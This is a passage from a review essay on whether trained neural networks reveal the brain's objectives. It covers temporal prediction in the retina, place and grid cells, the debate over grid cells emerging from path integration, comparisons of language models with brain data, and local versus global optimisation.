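The retina provides the clearest case for temporal prediction. In *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026) trained networks of spiking units on natural films, with a penalty on the energy used by their connections. They varied only the target, which was either the present frame or one a set time in the future. The predictive network developed counterparts of the four main types of primate ganglion cell, the neurons that send the retina's output to the brain. The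 network that encoded the present had no counterparts of parasol cells, which have large receptive fields and respond briefly to changes in light.

Taylor and colleagues used the networks to predict ganglion cell responses in macaques, marmosets, mice and salamanders. In every dataset, accuracy rose as the target moved further into the future, peaked between 56 and 128 milliseconds, and then fell. This gradual rise and fall is harder to attribute to an accidental feature of one control network. The energy penalty also contributed, since the receptive fields became broad and indistinct without it. Some models based on efficient coding of present input reproduce the even spacing of retinal receptive fields better than the predictive network.

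The retina model also shows how a response can look like a prediction error when no unit compares a prediction with its input. Some ganglion cells fire when a regular series of dark flashes stops, at about the time the next flash would have caused a response. About 16% of the predictive network's units did this, while the network trained on the present showed no substantial responses of this kind. The units still responded to the missing flash after Taylor and colleagues removed the connections between them. The responses seem to come mainly from input weights that change sign over time, combined with how each unit builds up charge and fires. The predictive objective shaped these responses, but they don't require a separate predictive computation.

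### Place cells as predictions

In the hippocampus, predictive theories concern where an animal will go next. The most influential uses the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993 as a way of learning about rewards. For a current location s and another location s′, it is

M(s, s′) = expected sum over t of γᵗ × [1 if the animal is at s′ after t steps, otherwise 0]

where t starts at zero, and γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later visits. To find the expected future reward at s, the animal multiplies each M(s, s′) by the reward at s′ and adds up the results.

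In 2017 Kimberly Stachenfeld, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman proposed that each place cell represents one location s′ and fires at s in proportion to M(s, s′). Suppose an animal runs one way along a track without returning, and γ is 0.5. The cell for position 5 has a value of 1 there, 0.5 at position 4, 0.25 at position 3, and 0 at position 6. Its field therefore extends back towards where the animal came from. If the animal wandered equally in both directions, the field would be symmetrical. The theory also implies that fields should stop at walls, because an animal beside a wall won't soon be on the other side.

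Place fields in rats shift backwards as the animals repeat a route. Mayank Mehta and colleagues, who discovered this, explained it by a local learning rule that strengthens connections from cells that fire earlier to cells that fire later. Such a rule could produce something close to the successor representation without any part of the brain computing an objective. The shift is good evidence that place cells carry predictive information, but we can't tell from it which process produced that information.

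Other researchers train a recurrent network to predict what an animal will see next as it explores. Daniel Levenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that every form of predictive training they tried produced units tuned to location. Only some of the networks could also generate plausible routes offline, as the hippocampus does when it replays past journeys. These networks had recurrent connections, received the animal's head direction and predicted several steps ahead. Replay may therefore be better evidence about the objective than place tuning is. Xiaoliang Luo, Robert Mok and Bradley Love found many place-like units even in object-recognition networks, including untrained ones, that were shown views of a room. Predictive training can also produce grid-like units, but in that case the choice of readout target raises further problems.

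### Prediction from other objectives

If predictive units can arise from objectives other than prediction, finding them in a brain is weaker evidence that the brain was optimised to predict. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks only to save energy. The networks saw handwritten digits in numerical order, starting again at zero after nine. Each of the 784 units received one pixel, and learning could change only the connections between units. At each step,

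aₜ = W hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

where xₜ is the new image, hₜ₋₁ is the units' previous output, W is the weights between them, and aₜ is each unit's total input. A unit's output was its total input, or zero if this was negative. The loss was the average size of aₜ, a stand-in for the energy cost of both firing and transmission between neurons.

The trained networks learned to inhibit the pixels of the expected digit. On average, about 17 units counted as prediction units because their input was consistently non-zero late in the sequence. Another 552 counted as error units because their response changed when a wrong digit appeared. When the researchers silenced the prediction units, the network could no longer improve its predictions as the sequence went on. Silencing the same number of other units had little effect. With colour photographs of objects in place of digits, the networks had only about two prediction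 units, but silencing them still harmed prediction.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the loss is zero when W hₜ₋₁ = −xₜ, that is, when the network's internal signal is the exact negative of the next image. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that minimising this loss amounts to predicting the negative of the input, but they did not build in the division of labour between prediction and error units. The experiment therefore shows that a predictive objective can produce a predictive computation, but it is weaker evidence that energy efficiency can replace that objective.

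The control networks support this reading. Networks trained to minimise only their output achieved low activity through strong, broad inhibition, so transmission used a lot of energy. Adding a penalty on weights brought their total energy use close to that of the original networks, but the control networks still relied on broad inhibition instead of sharp predictions. A network can therefore keep its energy use low without predicting particular inputs.

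In *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025) used the same kind of loss to train a network that received a series of glimpses of a scene along with signals about eye movements. The network learned to inhibit what each movement was about to bring into view by converting eye position into a position within the image, although the loss has no term for this conversion. In *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025) extended the approach to more realistic spiking units.

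The energy argument is disputed. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* treats predictive coding as a direct consequence of coding sequences efficiently, since a system can save energy by not sending what the receiver can predict. But *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception* (Gupta and Tabas, 2026) points out that the brain must also send the predictions, which may cancel the saving.

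Gupta and Tabas trained recurrent networks to recover the current chord from noisy sequences of chords from Bach's music, an objective that involves only the present. The input coded each of the 12 notes as 0 or 1 plus random noise. After training, the researchers froze the networks and fitted a linear readout to predict the next chord. At moderate noise levels, the readout from a network with 64 units did better than a model that received the current chord without noise. These networks had therefore kept information from earlier chords that helped to predict the next one.

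Standard methods for tracking a changing quantity show why perception can require prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction)

If the prediction is 10, the observation is 14 and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 11. The term in brackets is a prediction error, even though the goal is to estimate the present. When there is little noise, K is close to 1 and the prediction has little effect on the estimate. When there is too much noise, past observations are too poor to support a useful prediction. In the 64-unit networks, predictive information appeared when the noise had a standard deviation between 0.15 and 0.4. Gupta and Tabas calculate that the chance of identifying all 12 notes from one observation falls from over 99% to about 26% as noise increases across this range.

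The networks also showed error-like responses. In one piece, the size of the change in activity correlated at 0.85 with the size of the prediction error, largely because both depended on how many notes had changed. After controlling for that, the average correlation for networks of this size was at most 0.29. The effect is modest, but it shows that predictive information and error-like responses can arise without an objective that rewards prediction or low energy use.

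### Error responses in the cortex

Many neurons respond less to expected stimuli than to surprising ones. Aizenbud and colleagues distinguish positive error neurons, which fire more when the input is greater than predicted, from negative error neurons, which fire more when it is smaller. In one experiment, a mouse runs on a treadmill while images move past at a matching speed. When the images suddenly stop, some V1 neurons fire strongly, as negative error neurons should. But in 2021 Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem found similar responses to patterns whose motion was unrelated to the animal's running. Many of the responding neurons preferred slow movement, so ordinary tuning to speed could explain much of the effect.

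Adaptation is another alternative to predictive coding. Neurons respond less after repeated stimulation, so a rare stimulus can produce a large response because the neurons tuned to it have not been stimulated recently. To separate the two explanations, experimenters can accustom animals to a sequence such as A-A-A-B, then occasionally end it with another A. The B is an expected change, and the final A is a surprising repetition. Adaptation predicts a large response to the B, and predictive coding predicts one to the final A.

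Jacob Westerberg and colleagues used this design in 2024 with mice and monkeys, taking the mouse recordings from an earlier OpenScope project. Expected changes caused strong responses in sensory cortex. Surprising repetitions had little effect on firing in early visual areas and caused responses mainly in higher areas. This is evidence against the standard theory, in which errors arise in early areas and travel upwards. In 2026 Westerberg and Pieter Roelfsema argued more generally that interactions between sensory areas "defy predictive coding". In contrast, Alejandro Tabas and colleagues reported in 2025 that a dedicated error signal for missing sounds emerges in the auditory thalamus, below the cortex.

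The disagreement may partly reflect differences between kinds of surprise. Aizenbud and colleagues note that the evidence varies with species, sense and cortical layer. They propose recordings in mice and primates to test whether unexpected timing, mismatches with the animal's own movement and missing stimuli engage the same mechanism. If the same neurons signalled all three kinds of surprise, adaptation and ordinary tuning would be less plausible explanations for their responses.

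Even a clear result would be stronger evidence about the computation than about the objective. Taylor and colleagues optimised their networks for prediction, but the networks had no error units. Gupta and Tabas's networks had error-like responses although they were not optimised for prediction. An objective that operates through learning during life is a partial exception, because some neurons might then carry the error signal that changes the connections, as Singer and colleagues suggest. If no such signal exists, prediction could still have shaped the tuning through evolution.

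### Next-word prediction and the brain's response to language

Language models offer another test, because many learn by predicting the next word. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models with recordings of people reading or listening. Models that predicted words better generally also predicted brain responses better. Scores on other language tasks, such as judging whether sentences are grammatical, showed no such relationship. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction is fundamental to how the brain processes language.

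Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2022) looked for predictions directly, recording from electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy as they listened to a podcast. Activity before a word began contained information about that word, even after the researchers removed what the preceding word revealed about it.

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, propose instead that predicting words may be just one of many ways to discover useful features of language, and that any representation rich in such features would fit the brain well. They tested 97 representations from language models, translation systems and simpler tools against fMRI from five people who had each listened to about five hours of stories. They measured how well each representation predicted the brain's responses, the next word, and the internal features of a system that translates English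 into German. They also measured how well it predicted the other 96 representations, which they call its generality.

| Property of the representation | Correlation with fit to the brain |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.847 |
| Generality | 0.864 |
| Predicting English-to-German translation features | 0.780 |

None of the listeners spoke fluent German, so the correlation with German translation can't mean that their brains were optimised for translation. Likewise, a correlation with next-word prediction is not enough to identify prediction as the objective. The correlations with prediction and generality don't differ significantly, so these data don't show that generality is the better explanation. The measure of generality also depends on which representations are in the set, and this one included several language models.

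Antonello and Huth then compared the layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The last layers predicted the next word best, but layers 60% to 80% of the way through the network fit the brain best. In the smaller version, the twelfth and last layer explained no significant variance in any part of the cortex beyond what the ninth did. This is evidence against the idea that fMRI responses reflect explicit next-word predictions like those in GPT-2's last layer. It is much weaker evidence against prediction as the objective, because training to predict the next word also shaped the ninth layer.

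Antonello and Huth anticipate the reply that prediction might be only an objective, or might concern concepts instead of words. They consider such a theory too vague unless its supporters say what would refute it. One test would be to train the same architecture on the same text with different objectives. If several objectives produced an equally good fit, the case for next-word prediction in particular would be much weaker.

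Other studies have not settled the matter. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, found in fMRI from 304 people listening to stories that adding predictions over several timescales to a language model improved the model's fit to the data. Antonello and Huth, responding to an earlier study by the same group, are sceptical of this kind of evidence because information about future words could be useful for other reasons. Klavinskis-Whiting (2025), in *Exploring normative models of the visual and auditory systems*, found that networks with more general representations also predicted auditory responses better, which suggests that generality matters beyond language.

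The evidence from brain activity before a word begins has also weakened. The words "better late than" make "never" likely to come next, so a recording that reflected only the words heard so far would still contain information about the next one. Schönmann and colleagues (2026) concluded that such dependencies in the stimulus can explain the apparent encoding of future words, even if the brain does not predict them. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, likewise suggests that the statistical structure of language may explain it.

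## Grid cells and the path-integration hypothesis

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region with connections to and from the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular triangular lattice that covers the floor, even though nothing in the room has this layout. Since the discovery of grid cells in 2005, theorists have tried to explain the lattice by a task that the brain performs, and several groups have trained networks on that task to see whether grids appear. Some networks formed grids, but researchers disagree about which part of the training was responsible.

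### Modules and path integration

A grid cell's period is the distance between its neighbouring firing locations. Its lattice also has an orientation and a phase, which is the lattice's position relative to the room. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Cells in the same module share a period and an orientation but differ in phase, so their firing maps are shifted copies of one another. *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* reports at least four modules, arranged in overlapping bands along the region.

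An animal can keep track of its position in the dark by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration:

new position = old position + velocity × time

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, explain why shifted copies suit this task. On a track with 12 positions, an animal would need 12 place cells with one field each to distinguish every position, and a step to the right would activate the next cell. Two modules could distinguish the same positions with seven cells, if one had three cells and repeated every three positions and the other had four cells and repeated every four. The combination of active cells would then repeat only after 12 steps, and a step to the right would still activate the next cell in each module, wherever the animal was. If each cell fired at several scattered positions instead, the combinations could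 still identify every position, but the animal would have to learn the effect of a step separately at each position.

Experiments on animals support the link between grid cells and path integration. When researchers removed a type of glutamate receptor from the entorhinal cortex and nearby regions of mice, grid cells lost their regular firing patterns while other spatial cells kept theirs, and the mice became worse at path integration. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* decoded a mouse's accumulated movements from its grid cells, but could not determine whether the grid cells summed the movements or received the result from elsewhere.

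### Training networks to path-integrate

In 2018 two groups trained networks to path-integrate. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei gave a recurrent network a simulated animal's velocity and trained it to output the animal's coordinates. Some units fired in lattices, although the lattices were square in square rooms. Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a larger network to output the activity of simulated place cells. They reported that grid-like units "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Critics later called this idea the path integration hypothesis.

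Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found that Banino's units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Their own networks came much closer to real grid cells. A recurrent network received the velocity of a simulated animal wandering around a box 2.2 metres square, and learned to output the activity of simulated place cells. Sorscher and colleagues also required the hidden units' activity to be non-negative and penalised large recurrent weights. With non-negative activity, many units were active at points on a regular triangular lattice. The weight penalty helped the network keep tracking position beyond the walls of the training box.

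According to the paper's summary, grids arise in networks trained to path-integrate "under simple biologically plausible constraints". One constraint concerned the readout target. Each simulated place cell had an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, so its target activity peaked at one location and fell below its resting level in a ring around that location.

### From the target to the lattice

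In 2019 Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, had already worked out why such a target favours lattices. Their theory covers the last step of the network, in which weighted sums of the hidden units must reproduce the place cells. If the readout weights are as good as possible, a hidden unit with firing map g contributes most when it maximises

Σ g(x) S(x, x′) g(x′)

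with its total squared activity fixed. The sum runs over all pairs of positions, and S(x, x′) is the similarity between the target activities at x and x′.

If the simulated place cells cover the room evenly, S depends only on the distance between the two positions. The best maps are then built from plane waves, which look like evenly spaced stripes. A wave's score depends on how strongly the place cells' tuning curve contains its spatial frequency k, which is 2π divided by the distance between stripes.

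A common centre-surround curve is the difference of Gaussians, a narrow bump minus a wider one. Suppose that the narrow bump has width σ, the wide one has width 2σ, and excitation and inhibition balance overall. The strength of frequency k is then proportional to

e^(−σ²k²/2) − e^(−2σ²k²)

This is zero for a uniform pattern (k = 0), close to zero for very fine stripes, and greatest at k = 0.96/σ, where the stripes are about 6.5σ apart. If σ is 12 cm, the target favours stripes 78 cm apart. Doubling σ doubles this distance. A plain Gaussian target has only the first term, which is greatest at k = 0, so it favours the broadest patterns that fit in the room. In a square box these are waves parallel to the walls, which combine into the square grids of some earlier networks.

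The target determines the favoured frequency of the waves but not their direction. Waves of that frequency score equally well in every direction, and so do their mixtures, much as a readout can work equally well from a rotated population and the original one. Without a further constraint, the networks formed irregular patterns.

The requirement that activity be non-negative selects among the mixtures. If each pattern has a mean squared activity of 1, a single set of stripes dips to −1.41 and two sets at right angles dip to −2. Three sets at 60 degrees to one another, with their peaks aligned, form a triangular lattice that rises to 2.45 but dips only to −1.22. Sorscher and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. They added a mild penalty on negative activity to the objective and showed that the choice between patterns depends on a term in which waves interact in threes, and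 only if their frequency vectors sum to zero. Three vectors of equal length sum to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on three architectures. All three formed square lattices when the place fields were broad Gaussians, irregular patterns when the fields had an inhibitory surround, and triangular lattices when activity or weights also had to be non-negative. One was a single-layer network that received the place cells' activity directly. It had no velocity input and never path-integrated, so path integration can't be necessary for a triangular lattice. They accept that finding grid cells does not by itself imply path integration.

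### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration to test how often the task produces grid cells. They varied the architecture, activation function, optimiser, loss and readout target, concentrating on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have favoured the hypothesis. They counted a network as having learned the task if its position error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a high grid score, which measures the six-fold symmetry of a firing map. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had grid-like activity.

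Whether grids appeared depended on the target. Networks did not form them when they had to output x and y coordinates, a distance and an angle, or Gaussian place cells without an inhibitory surround. Adding a surround produced grids only if it had the right strength. The papers by Sorscher's group describe a target whose centre and surround have equal heights, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code used a different formula, a difference of softmaxes, which rescales the two bumps. Networks trained on the published formula formed no grids. With equal heights, the wider surround outweighs the centre and the uniform pattern scores highest, so there is no favoured period.

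Under the theory, lattices can also form with some other combinations of heights. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks on differences of Gaussians with such combinations. Only one had better grid scores than the softmax networks, and two networks that differed from it only in random seed scored poorly.

The target also determined the period of the grids. The period increased with the width the programmer chose for the simulated place fields, as the theory implies. Almost every network had a single module, whereas animals have several.

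Unlike these targets, real place cells have no known inhibitory surround of this kind, many have several fields, and the fields vary in width. Schaeffer and colleagues gave some networks targets with several fields per cell and widths between 6 cm and 1 metre, but kept the favourable softmax formula. These networks tracked position as accurately as before but formed no grids.

The trained networks nevertheless predict recordings from the entorhinal cortex well. Sorscher and colleagues used regression to predict the firing maps of 778 rat neurons from their network's units, and the fit was nearly as good as one based on another animal's neurons. But Banino's network did about as well, and so did random maps that matched the recordings only in average activity and correlations. As with the vision networks, the regression may be too flexible to distinguish between models. Schaeffer and colleagues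 found that architectures whose activity varied along more dimensions scored higher, and suggest that this may explain the good fits better than any detailed similarity to the brain.

### The reply and the counter-reply

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that the new results agreed with their theory, since grids appeared "precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and were absent when it predicted they should be. They also defended the claim that grids are robust to changes in the width of the softmax target, and released code in which Gaussian targets produced square lattices.

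Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that they objected to researchers choosing an unlikely readout target that leads to grids and then crediting path integration. They said they had never objected to fine-tuning itself. In their view, the theory is about the frequencies in the target and would apply equally to a network that receives no velocity signal.

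Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed that the theory's predictions were precise. The new Gaussian networks had a more elaborate architecture, and their lattices disappeared when dropout (the random silencing of units during training) was reduced or the learning rate or optimiser was changed. The networks could still path-integrate after these changes. In the simpler recurrent networks, Gaussian targets with widths from 5 to 50 cm produced no lattices beyond what smoothed noise would give. Non-negative activity made units more triangular, as predicted, but it also increased the number of square patterns in the same networks. Sorscher's group had shown robust grids for target widths between 11 and 13 cm, but over a range of 8 to 20 cm, grids appeared at some widths and not others.

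The theory therefore predicts well which targets favour lattices, but it predicts less reliably what a trained recurrent network will do. Dorrell and Whittington think that sensitivity to parameters is not fatal, since the brain could use the parameters that work. They regard the inhibitory surround as a bigger problem because place cells don't appear to have one. The hippocampus could still influence grid cells, because place cells develop first and silencing part of the hippocampus disrupts grid cells. But neither fact shows that real place cells have the inhibitory surround that the theory needs.

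Networks that output coordinates and networks that output centre-surround place cells can path-integrate about equally well, so the task they share can't explain why only some of them have grids. The objective still caused the grids, because the readout target is part of the loss, but calling that loss "path integration" wrongly credits the task with an effect of the output format. The output format also affected tuning, though more mildly, in Andersen and Zipser's model of area 7a. To credit a task with some tuning, researchers should show that the tuning persists when the network outputs the same answer in other formats.

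Researchers still make the broader claim. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025) say their navigation system developed grid-like units because it learned to predict its own motion, without spatial supervision.

### What path integration adds

Path integration does affect grid cells, but its clearest effect is on how the lattices relate to one another. Dorrell and Whittington set out four facts that a theory of grid cells should explain:

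- Each cell fires in a triangular lattice.
- The cells in a module have shifted copies of the same lattice.
- There are several modules with different lattices.
- Some cells, called conjunctive cells, fire in a lattice only when the animal faces a particular direction.

Theories that require only an efficient code for position can explain the first fact with a suitable target, but not the second. They predict two groups of lattices rotated by 30 degrees from each other, which experimenters have not observed. When researchers also require path integration, the lattices line up. This comparison changes the task but keeps the same kind of target, so it is much better evidence for an effect of path integration than the appearance of grids in a single trained network.

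The reason is that shifted copies are a poor code by the standard of efficiency alone. In the three-cell module on the track, positions 1, 4, 7 and 10 look the same to every cell. If the cells repeated at different intervals, one could distinguish positions that another confused. But a step to the right would then no longer have the same effect everywhere. Dorrell and Whittington express the need for a consistent effect as

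g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x)

where g(x) is the population's activity at position x, and the weights W depend on the movement Δx but not on the starting position.

The third fact depends on how the objective measures the quality of the code. A linear measure, in their terms, keeps rewarding the network for separating two positions even when their codes are already very different. A nonlinear measure stops doing so. One version penalises each pair of positions that should be distinct by

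e^(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the distance between their codes and σ now sets how much separation is enough. Increasing d from 0.5σ to σ lowers the penalty from 0.88 to 0.61. Increasing it from 3σ to 3.5σ lowers it by less than 0.01. The network therefore gains most by separating the positions it still confuses, which favours codes that identify a position by a combination of cells. A later stage of the brain would need nonlinear processing to read such a code.

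Dorrell and Whittington computed the best codes under each combination of requirements, with non-negative activity of fixed overall size and few neurons:

| Measure of code quality | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

Ordinary place cells were best in all four cases when there were more neurons than positions to distinguish. Grid cells are the best code when neurons are scarce and the code must also support path integration, so they are not the most efficient code for position in general.

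The review concludes that researchers largely agree on three ingredients: path integration, an accurate position code that a nonlinear readout can use, and biological constraints such as low, non-negative firing rates. Only two of the models it covers derive several aligned modules as the best solution. One is Dorrell and Whittington's own, and the other comes from a group led by Schaeffer, which trained its network without simulated place cells as targets. Schaeffer's criticism was thus compatible with explaining grid cells by an objective that includes more than path integration.

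Theorists chose these ingredients already knowing the grid-cell responses they wanted to explain, so predictions about new data are more persuasive. The theory predicts that neighbouring modules should differ slightly in orientation, which matches measurements. It does worse in three dimensions, where theories of this kind almost always predict densely packed lattices, but grid cells recorded in animals moving through three-dimensional spaces seem to have irregularly scattered fields.

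### Band cells

No model yet accounts for all four facts, and the conjunctive cells are the main obstacle. In hand-designed models of path integration, these cells update the estimate of position. A grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same lattice, and these excite grid cells whose lattices are shifted in the direction of movement. Estimates of the connections between real entorhinal neurons match this arrangement. Networks that learn to path-integrate seem to use a different mechanism.

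Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, trained a version of Sorscher's network in three simulated rooms, each with its own arrangement of place cells. Of the 4,096 units, they identified 604 whose joint activity formed a torus, the same doughnut-shaped surface that the joint activity of a module of grid cells forms. Most of these 604 units were band cells, which fire in parallel stripes. Only 56 of the 604 were also among the 604 units with the highest grid scores, whereas chance would give about 89.

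Schøyen and colleagues then silenced units and measured the error in the network's estimate of position. Silencing the units with the highest grid scores increased the error about as much as silencing units at random, but silencing band cells increased it much more. After they had silenced 200 band cells, the torus broke down and the network almost completely lost its ability to path-integrate.

Sorscher and colleagues had reported that silencing the best grid cells seriously harmed performance, while silencing the least grid-like units had little effect. The two experiments used different comparisons, so both results could be true. Losing the best grid cells could harm a network more than losing the least grid-like units, but no more than losing a random selection. The networks also differed in how many rooms they had learned. Sorscher and colleagues did not test band cells separately, so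 their result doesn't show that grid cells did the path integration.

An analysis by Tianhao Chu and colleagues, which Dorrell and Whittington describe, explains how a network can track position without grid cells. The network splits movement in two dimensions into movements along two directions. For each direction, a ring of band cells tracks how far the animal has gone, and together the two rings determine its position. The network then combines the band cells' striped firing patterns into triangular lattices because the readout target favours them. On this account, the grid cells of these networks belong mainly to the output stage, so the task shaped the band cells and the readout target shaped the grid cells.

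Other networks path-integrate without grid cells. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes one and concludes that other spatial cells may also be able to path-integrate, but that real grid cells may still contribute. The mouse experiment with the missing receptors suggests that they do. An artificial network can show that path integration doesn't require grid cells, but not which cells a mouse relies on.

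### Grids without place-cell targets

A newer model is trained without simulated place cells and without position as a target. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a recurrent network to predict its next sensory observation from the current one, partly masked, and from how far it had turned and how fast it was moving. Of its 2,048 units, 58 met their criterion for grid cells and 307 met their criterion for place cells.

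The objective alone was not sufficient here either. The network obeyed Dale's law, under which each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. When Wang and colleagues removed only this constraint, the number of grid-like units among those without direct input fell from 58 to 3. The count also varied across random starting points, averaging 30 with a standard deviation of 19, while the number of place-like units stayed close to 299. A looser threshold for classifying units as grid-like raised the count in the original network to 542.

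This model answers the objection that the programmers put centre-surround place cells into the target. The target still has some influence, because Wang and colleagues generated the observations so that nearby locations looked alike. Sorscher and colleagues point out that any stable spatial signals with the right pattern of similarity between locations could replace their place cells. Training the same network on observations with different spatial statistics would test whether the grids depend on this pattern.

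### Modules from smooth gradients

Older models produce grids without training or a task objective. They arrange neurons on a sheet, where each neuron's connections favour nearby activity and suppress activity further away. This creates a regular pattern of active patches, which velocity signals shift across the sheet as the animal moves. Sorscher and colleagues showed that learning in their networks follows nearly the same mathematics, with the similarity of the target activities in place of the connections between neurons. Both the connections in the older models and the target similarities in the trained networks have a centre-surround shape, which selects one spatial frequency.

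These models have to explain why grid cells form distinct modules, with the grid period changing in steps, when many other properties of entorhinal neurons change smoothly along the region. In *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules*, Kang and Balasubramanian (2019) found that distinct modules form if the reach of inhibition increases smoothly along the region and neurons at different levels excite one another.

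Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025), in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*, proposed a more general mechanism called peak selection. One set of local interactions favours several particular periods, while another varies smoothly along the region and changes their relative strength. Suppose that the connections amplify a 40 cm pattern by a factor that falls steadily from 1.3 at the top of the region to 0.9 at the bottom, and a 56 cm pattern by a factor that rises steadily from 0.9 to 1.3. If the stronger pattern suppresses the weaker, the period is 40 cm throughout the upper half and jumps to 56 cm at the midpoint, even though nothing in the tissue changes abruptly there.

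Khona expects that the grid period can jump without any gene or intrinsic cell property changing abruptly at the same place, according to MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*. The model also implies that a larger brain region would have the same number of modules, each proportionally larger, and that the periods of successive modules should be in simple ratios.

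Peak selection explains how modules could form during development but does not explain why evolution produced the gradients and connections behind them. Selection for accurate navigation might have produced them, which would make peak selection compatible with Dorrell and Whittington's account. Even then, the existence of several distinct grid-cell modules would be weaker evidence for a navigational objective, because the same gradients and connections would produce modules whatever the cells were for.

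The modules' exact periods may be more informative. Dorrell and Whittington's theory predicts that they should avoid harmonic ratios, in which one module's spatial frequency is a whole-number multiple of another's. The ratios that Khona and colleagues predict also seem to match the measurements well. Recording several modules at once in the same animal is difficult, and few experiments have done it, so the existing data aren't yet enough to distinguish the two accounts.

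## Local and global optimisation

In most of the trained networks that formed grids, training adjusted every weight to reduce a single loss at the output. In the older models, each neuron interacted only with others on its sheet, and nothing measured how well the sheet performed a task. Calling the training global and the interactions local is ambiguous, because these words can refer to at least four distinctions, and whether a claim about tuning is true can depend on which one is meant.

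### What "local" and "global" can mean

"Global" and "local" may describe how much of a system an objective belongs to. A global objective belongs to the whole system, and training adjusts every connection to meet it, whereas a local objective belongs to a single unit, layer or region. InceptionV1 had a global objective because all its layers were trained on one loss. The four stacked networks of Singer and colleagues had local objectives because each learned only to predict the next activity of the network below it.

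"Local" and "global" may instead describe the information a synapse uses when it changes. Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, count plasticity as local if it depends only on the activity of the two neurons the synapse connects, and possibly on a neuromodulator, a chemical such as dopamine that reaches many neurons at once. Backpropagation is not local by this definition: when the network in the earlier example misclassified part of a cat as a dog, the change in a hidden unit's incoming weight depended on the unit's outgoing weights and on the errors at both outputs.

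In mathematics, a global minimum is the lowest point of the loss, while a local minimum is only lower than the points around it. Gradient descent uses the slope at its current position, so it may settle in a local minimum and miss a lower one elsewhere. Theories that compute the best possible code describe a global minimum, which a developing animal may never reach. In the convex problems that Dorrell, Latham and Whittington analyse, every local minimum is also a global one.

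Finally, learning methods differ in whether they account for how a system's outputs affect the world. Suppose a network forecasts the queue at a ferry terminal, and the terminal displays the forecast. People respond to the display in such a way that any forecast between 10 and 50 is correct on average, but long queues vary more than short ones. Ordinary training compares each forecast with the queue that formed and treats that queue as fixed, so it does not push the network towards forecasting short queues, even though this would reduce its errors. Policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method, would push the network that way, because it makes outputs more likely when good results follow, however the outputs led to them.

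An animal's movements also affect its later input. If learning took account of how movements change later prediction errors, an animal could keep those errors low by staying somewhere dark and quiet. Anyone proposing that the brain minimises prediction error therefore needs to specify whether the objective covers only the predictions or also the behaviour that determines the input.

### Selection for learning rules

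Evolution makes it harder to say which objective a brain is optimised for, because one optimisation process can select another. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes and something like 100 trillion synapses, so genes cannot set each synapse separately. They influence the types of cell, the rough wiring and the rules by which synapses change with experience. Those rules may optimise something quite different from the number of offspring.

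Learning rules can produce outcomes that selection never favoured. A newly hatched gosling learns to follow the first large moving thing it sees, which is nearly always its mother. Goslings that saw the zoologist Konrad Lorenz first followed him instead. The rule worked as usual, but following Lorenz did not serve the purpose for which selection had favoured the rule. Similarly, the cats that wore goggles developed unusually sharp orientation tuning. Their ancestors never wore goggles, so selection cannot have favoured this particular outcome, although it may have favoured a rule that adapts neurons to whatever orientations are present.

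The searches of Yamins, Hong and colleagues had the same nested structure. An outer search varied the network design, and an inner procedure trained only the classifier on top, so the inner procedure had no effect on the units' tuning. To explain a unit's response by an objective, we need to know which process set the weights that determine that response.

### Local synapses and population-wide goals

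A synapse can contribute to a wide goal without information about the rest of the system. In 1982 Erkki Oja published a simple rule of this kind. Take a unit whose output y is the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. In the simplest version of Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a weight grows in proportion to the product of its input and the output. Such weights grow without limit. Oja added a term that holds them back:

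change in wᵢ = η y (xᵢ − y wᵢ)

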